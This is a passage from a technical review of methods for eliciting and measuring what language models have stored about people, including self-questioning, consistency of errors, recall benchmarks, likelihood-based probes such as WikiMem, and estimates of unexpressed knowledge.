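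How often a model repeats the same wrong answer also depends on the subject of the questions. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompt format on multiple-choice tests and recorded how often a model's choice changed. On TruthfulQA, GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, was right about 20% of the time and changed its choice on 23% of the questions. It gave the same answer every time on the other 77%, and at most 20% can have been consistently right, so at least 57% were consistently wrong. On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 19%.

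TruthfulQA is a collection of misconceptions, so the 57% is weak evidence about ordinary biographical facts. It does show how entrenched a model's errors can become when the training data repeats a falsehood. Ganesh and colleagues also found that common detection methods mostly detect whether an answer is consistent, not whether it is correct. This is a flaw for fact-checking, but it is closer to what self-questioning needs, because self-questioning aims to find what a model has stored, true or not.

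Stronger models can also make many errors when their answers largely agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some of that agreement came from a preference for answer options in certain positions, which would not affect open questions about a person.

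Reasoning may make repeated errors more common among the mistakes that remain. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters were identical, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If a model gives five wrong answers, three the same and two different from those and from each other, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3. Turning reasoning on raised $C$ in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems.

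Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, so the total number of repeated errors need not rise. The tests used maths and exam questions, and nobody has shown that reasoning also makes a larger share of errors repeat when the questions are about people. If it does, a consistency filter will catch a smaller share of a reasoning model's fabrications.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports medical experiments in which consistency was linked to mistakes only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which subjects the model would get wrong. These results give no support for treating a model's most consistent answers as its most suspicious ones, even in areas where it is known to make mistakes.

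### Telling stored errors from steady guesses

A model's answer can be a guess even if it is the same every time. For example, a model might give Oslo as an unknown person's birthplace because the surname is Norwegian.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) suggests how such guesses arise. For some relations, one simple rule approximately turns the model's internal representation of any subject, $s$, into that of the matching object, $o$:

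$$o\approx Ws+b$$

The same $W$ and $b$ apply to every subject, so the rule also produces an object for a subject the model has never encountered. The researchers tested four models on invented subjects, using 15 relations. The better such a rule fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an object, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They did not measure whether the answers stayed the same, but a fixed rule applied to the same name should tend to give the same result.

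TOFU probably contains examples of this. DirectQA and MAGE both recovered Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which counts as a stored fact because the researchers fine-tuned the model on it. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model could give this answer without any training on him. Asking the model the same question before fine-tuning would show whether it does.

A real person's facts were usually in the training data from the start, so there is no earlier version of the model without them. Researchers could instead compare the model's answers with those it gives for invented names. Suppose they ask for the birthplace and birth year of 100 made-up novelists with Norwegian names, and the model places 97 of them in Norway but gives only three a birth year of 1964. If it then consistently says that Solvane was born in Norway in 1964, the year is probably stored,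 but the country could be stored or guessed. This comparison can't identify a stored fact that is also the obvious guess, as many true facts about people are.

If a model has a clear entity cell for someone, a neuron tied to that person, another test would be to suppress it. This should make a stored birth year harder to recall but leave the model able to guess one from the surname. The test would work only where the model has such a neuron, and it may well not have one for an obscure novelist.

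Whether an answer is stored or guessed matters for deletion. Training the model not to answer "Norway" for one person could weaken the rule it uses for everyone with a similar name. That would fit the damage from unstored facts in the CONFS experiments. The model could also make the same guess again if someone worded the question differently.

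## Stored facts that questioning fails to bring out

Besides adding guesses to the inventory, self-questioning can miss facts that the model has stored. These omissions are hard to study starting from only the entity's name, because a fact that never comes up can't be checked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead started from facts in Wikipedia and tested whether models that failed to answer a question had never learned the fact or just couldn't recall it.

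### Facts a model holds but cannot recall

Each fact in their benchmark, WikiProfile, links two things in an article, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. An automated pipeline started with 5,000 candidate facts and kept 2,150, with ten questions for each:

| Type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | Continue the article from just before the answer |
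| Contextual | 1 | Answer a question placed after the same stretch of article |
| Direct | 2 | Name the club, given the band |
| Reverse | 2 | Name the band, given the club |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Answer the direct and reverse questions with four options to choose from |

A model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the first two tests, which recreate the context where the fact probably appeared in training. It counts as knowing the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions, none of which includes the article.

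Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, with and without reasoning before the answer. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Recall failures made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that weren't encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that the model had encoded but couldn't recall grew to as much as 40%.

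Stored facts are hardest to recall when their subject is obscure. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second.

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74% of the reverse ones. But when given options to choose from, most models did slightly better on the reverse questions. A model that can't produce a name may still recognise it, which could explain some of the one-way marriages in Ghosh and colleagues' audit.

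The overall recall figures probably overstate the problem, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, however the question is put. If the answers are independent, it passes any one test 59% of the time, at least one of the two encoding tests 84% of the time, and all four of the others only 12% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of such facts would count as encoded but not recalled, even though the article makes no difference to the answers. Calderon and colleagues found that their conclusions held with other pass marks, but this imbalance remains at any pass mark. GPT-5's 82.9% on direct questions is a better guide for self-questioning, which mostly asks about the entity by name.

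Kim and colleagues' definition of a memorised fact requires the model to reproduce the fact consistently when prompted. If a model names the Boardwalk after a paragraph about Oasis but not in reply to a plain question, whether it meets this definition depends on the prompt.

### Questions the model never thinks to ask

In self-questioning, the model has to write its own questions, whereas in WikiProfile the researchers supply them. A model that can't recall a fact is also unlikely to think of a question about it. Some questions, such as where a person was born, apply to almost anyone. But if Ingrid Solvane, the invented novelist, once worked as a lighthouse keeper, the model probably wouldn't ask which lighthouse she kept unless it had already recalled the job.

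A fact can therefore be missed because the model generates no question about it or because it fails to recall the answer. Suppose a model can recall 80% of the facts it has encoded about Solvane when asked, but its questions cover only 40% of them. If coverage and recall are independent, it recovers 32% of the facts. If its questions cover only facts it can recall, it recovers 40%. In both cases, most of the missing facts are ones its questions never covered.

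Ma and colleagues' TOFU experiments show this second kind of loss almost in isolation, because their model answered the questions it was trained on nearly word for word but seldom generated those questions itself. Poor recall is likely to increase the losses for a real person with little public presence.

### Reasoning and hints

Models recall many more stored facts when they reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that for models trained to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. The gains were largest for obscure facts and reverse questions. For GPT-5, reasoning narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

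Reasoning helps a model recall facts even when the question involves no real deduction, which is surprising. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is the extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on another, compared with 45.7%. On the first set, the benefit shrank once this filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

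The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. The researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning turned off, and this recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

This supports procedures that use recalled facts as cues for further questions, as MAGE does. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer, so an invented cue could lead to more invented facts, as it does in a crawl.

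*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that their default reasoning is not their best for recalling stored facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve it.

A much smaller hint can be enough if it is correct. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

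The first token can also make the answer easier to guess, just as someone who hears that the 1900 Olympic city starts with "P" can guess Paris. To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers gave four of the models both the correct start and an incorrect one of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, which is a real but modest sign of recognition.

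The models rarely found the right start to an answer without help. When Llama-3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions, but it usually ranked its original wrong answer above the correct one. The search therefore gained little, and the useful hint still had to come from someone who knew the answer.

### Testing candidate values by their likelihood

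Sampling a model's answers repeatedly can fail to bring out a fact it has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model knows an answer perfectly, as measured by comparing its scores for right and wrong answers, but is very unlikely to generate the right one even once in many attempts. Researchers can still detect such a fact by supplying the possible answers and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them.

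WikiMem, which Staufer introduced in *What Should LLMs Forget* in July 2025, tests whether a language model has stored facts about people. It takes a true value from Wikidata, such as someone's birthplace, and compares it with 100 values that belong to other people. It repeats the comparison in 11 wordings, such as "was born in" and "comes from".

The basic measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is lower when the model finds a sentence more probable. For a person $h$ and a candidate value $v$, the score is

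$$s(h,v)=\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v)-\text{NLL}(h,v)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v)-\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "This person", and $\tilde h$ stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much the real name raises the probability of the value, and the second subtracts the average effect of the scrambled names. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 1, so the generic subject cancels out:

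$$s(h,v)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]-\text{NLL}(h,v)$$

The score is then just how much more probable the value is after the real name than after similar-looking ones.

Suppose a model has stored that Solvane lives in Bodø, a town in northern Norway, but answers "Oslo" when asked. With made-up NLLs for the town names alone, four candidates might compare as follows:

| Town | After "This person" | After "Ingrid Solvane" | After scrambled names | Score |
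|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodø | 7.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Bergen | 5.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Oslo | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Paris | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 |

After Solvane's name, Oslo has a probability of about 0.30 and Bodø about 0.14, so greedy decoding gives Oslo. But Oslo is nearly as probable after the scrambled names, which suggests that it is a guess based on a Norwegian-sounding name. The real name raises Bodø's probability far more, so Bodø ranks first and WikiMem counts the residence as memorised.

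It also measures how clearly the top candidate stands out. Bodø leads the next candidate by 1.8. The other three towns trail Bodø, so their leads are −1.8, −1.9 and −2.3. The four leads have an average of −1.05 and a standard deviation of 1.66, so Bodø's lead is (1.8 + 1.05)/1.66, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the average.

The calibration can hide facts that the model has stored. If Solvane did live in Oslo, the scrambled names could cancel out most of the evidence that the model had stored this. This may also explain why the method found so little memorisation of people's sex or gender. Many first names reveal gender, and a variant such as "Jane Eod" keeps the first name, so the calibration would remove much of the signal. Staufer suggests that safety training may have suppressed this memorisation in chat models, but the rate was already low in the base models.

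### Results for 200 people, and the price of the method

The main experiment covered 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. It tested five attributes: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. The paper reports testing 15 models, though its results table lists nine.

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. The paper describes this strict rate in two ways, as the share of wordings in which a true value ranked first and as a requirement that it rank first in all 11 wordings. If a true value has to rank first in only one wording, the rate for well-known people exceeds 80% on every attribute. Chance can't explain that figure, because a single true value among 100 false ones would rank first in about 1% of random attempts, and in at least one of 11 independent attempts about 10% of the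 time.

The choice of rule could matter legally. *What Should LLMs Forget* notes that European data protection law considers whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means, so one successful wording might be enough.

Larger models did not always memorise more. For lesser-known people, the rate was 18.7% for LLaMA 3.1 70B and 22.4% for the 8B model. When the true value did rank first, larger models tended to favour it by a wider margin. Adding other true facts about the person to the sentence lowered memorisation rates in every model, whereas the lists in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments helped. But WikiMem measures the true value's advantage over alternatives, and extra context can make several alternatives more plausible at once.

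Like the LAMA and BEAR probes, the method needs candidate values from outside the model. These are easy to list for some attributes, such as birth year, but nobody can list every novel Solvane might have written. A list of every plausible birth year would include both her real one, 1961, and the false one the model has stored, 1964. If 1964 ranked first, the true year would count as not memorised under WikiMem's rule, but anyone looking at the ranking could see the stored error.

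Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that WikiMem needs. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the method by giving the model the first two characters of a value, a hint much like Sok and colleagues' first token. The resulting scores reliably separated famous people from invented ones across eight models.

Staufer and Morehouse then studied 303 residents of the European Union and found that GPT-4o could give 11 of 50 attributes with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had stored facts about these people, because a name is a strong clue to gender and language, and the most common answer is often right. They point out that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are much more common in parts of Europe than worldwide, and a name can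 suggest where someone's family comes from.

### When new facts dry up

Without a list of candidates, a procedure can keep asking until the model has nothing new to offer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, compared four ways of doing this:

- Sequential questioning asks "What else?" after each answer.
- Reflective questioning has the model look for gaps in its list and then fill them.
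- A taxonomy divides the subject into branches and each branch into smaller ones, then questions the model separately about each of the smallest.
- Personas have the model answer as several kinds of expert, who all add to one list.

A run stops after 15 turns, or earlier if a turn adds less than 1% to the list, if less than 10% of the turn's statements are new, or if fewer than three are new. If the list has 200 statements and the next turn produces 25, of which two are new, the list grows by 1%, which would not end the run. The run still stops, because only 8% of the turn's statements are new and because two is below the minimum of three.

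The researchers tested the strategies on Llama-3.1 405B in three fields: deep learning, machine-learning systems and probabilistic methods. A second model removed duplicates and rejected statements that were false, vague or empty. The table shows the average yield relative to the smallest taxonomy. The last column shows this yield divided by the number of branches or personas, counting sequential and reflective questioning as one each.

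| Strategy | Branches or personas | Yield | Yield for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Reflective | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Taxonomy, 2 × 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Taxonomy, 3 × 3 | 9 | 2.15 | 0.24 |
| Taxonomy, 5 × 5 | 25 | 5.98 | 0.24 |
| 3 personas | 3 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| 10 personas | 10 | 2.87 | 0.29 |
| 20 personas | 20 | 4.19 | 0.21 |

The largest taxonomy recovered the most, about 21 times as much as sequential questioning. With a small budget, 20 personas recovered more per dollar.

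The last column shows why a lack of new statements is poor evidence that a model has nothing more stored. Sequential questioning about a whole field produced roughly as many statements as questioning about one of its 25 branches. If sequential questioning had stopped because the model had nothing more stored, the other 24 branches should have added almost nothing. Instead, it stopped either because "What else?" could bring out no more statements or because it reached the 15-turn limit. Even the largest taxonomy may not have come close to bringing out everything the model had stored, because the yield from each branch stayed the same as the number of branches grew from four to 25.

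Yang and colleagues define a model's "extractable knowledge frontier" as what a fixed procedure can extract from the model, and they say that the frontier depends on the procedure.

### Larger models and the small overlap between lists

A later comparison of three sizes of Llama-3.1 used the largest taxonomy. Recall here means a model's share of the statements pooled from all three models, so it differs from recall against a known target set.

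| Model | Recall | Statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 27.3% | 81.2% |
| 70B | 36.9% | 89.0% |
| 405B | 39.0% | 87.7% |

The larger models produced more, although most of the gain came between 8B and 70B. Yang and colleagues call this a knowledge scaling law, but the three models shared almost none of their statements. Their recall figures add up to 103.2%, and they would add up to exactly 100% if the three lists had nothing in common.

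The three models' lists of statements about deep learning barely overlap, probably because each list is a small sample of what the model knows, or because the search for duplicates missed many statements that make the same point. Models from one family are unlikely to know almost entirely different things about the subject. The second model had instructions to treat two statements as distinct if one gave more specific detail, which would let many near-repeats through. In either case, the recall figures mainly compare how many acceptable statements each model produced, and are a poor measure of how much of its knowledge the procedure reached.

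Deduplication within each model's own list removed only 2.9% of the statements. Runs that had run out of new statements should contain more repetition, so many runs probably ended at the 15-turn limit.

These results concern topics, not named entities. A model with a general understanding of deep learning can keep composing new, true statements about it, but if it has stored only 20 facts about Solvane, it can only repeat them or invent more. The stopping rule would also need adjusting, because it would immediately end a run that found two new facts about her per turn. Questions based on a taxonomy of her life, with headings such as childhood, marriage and prizes, might bring out facts that an open question misses, but they would also lead to more fabrications.

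### Estimating what remains

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate how much a model has left to say from how often each item has already come up. The idea comes from ecology, where many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. If $n_s$ items have come up exactly $s$ times, the simplest version predicts that doubling the number of answers will add

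$$n_1-n_2+n_3-\dots$$

new items. With 40 items seen once, 15 seen twice, five seen three times and none seen more often, the prediction is 30.

They used a more stable version to extrapolate to 100 further batches of the same size. They asked GPT-4o 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems and got 702 distinct theorems that they could confirm in outside sources. The estimated total was 1,189, so the model had named about 59% of that total. They report that models in their experiments typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. The estimates were accurate when they hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, but these tests extrapolated to at most three further batches.

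Even this estimate covers only what the same prompt would eventually produce, because a fact that the prompt never brings out doesn't affect the counts. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems found and the estimated total.

Applying the method to a person would be harder still. The researchers removed false answers by checking theorems and diseases against outside databases, but self-questioning has no such check. If a model invents 30 different prizes for Solvane, each once, the formula treats them as 30 rare facts and predicts many more.

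Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use reinforcement learning to search for the edge of a model's knowledge. GLM-4-9B writes questions for the smaller model being tested and earns a reward when the uncertainty of the answer changes sharply from one question to the next. Wang and Lu measure uncertainty as entropy, which is high when many next words are about equally probable. Questions with an entropy of 40 or less count as answerable, and those with 170 or more count as unanswerable.

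One of the answerable questions asks which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, and one of the unanswerable ones asks whether human creativity has limits. The second has no settled answer, so it doesn't help much in identifying which facts the model lacks. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of a single next token can't exceed about 11 nats, so a value of 170 must be a total over many tokens, which a long answer can reach more easily than a short one. The search covers academic topics instead of named entities, and it uses a second model to generate the questions.
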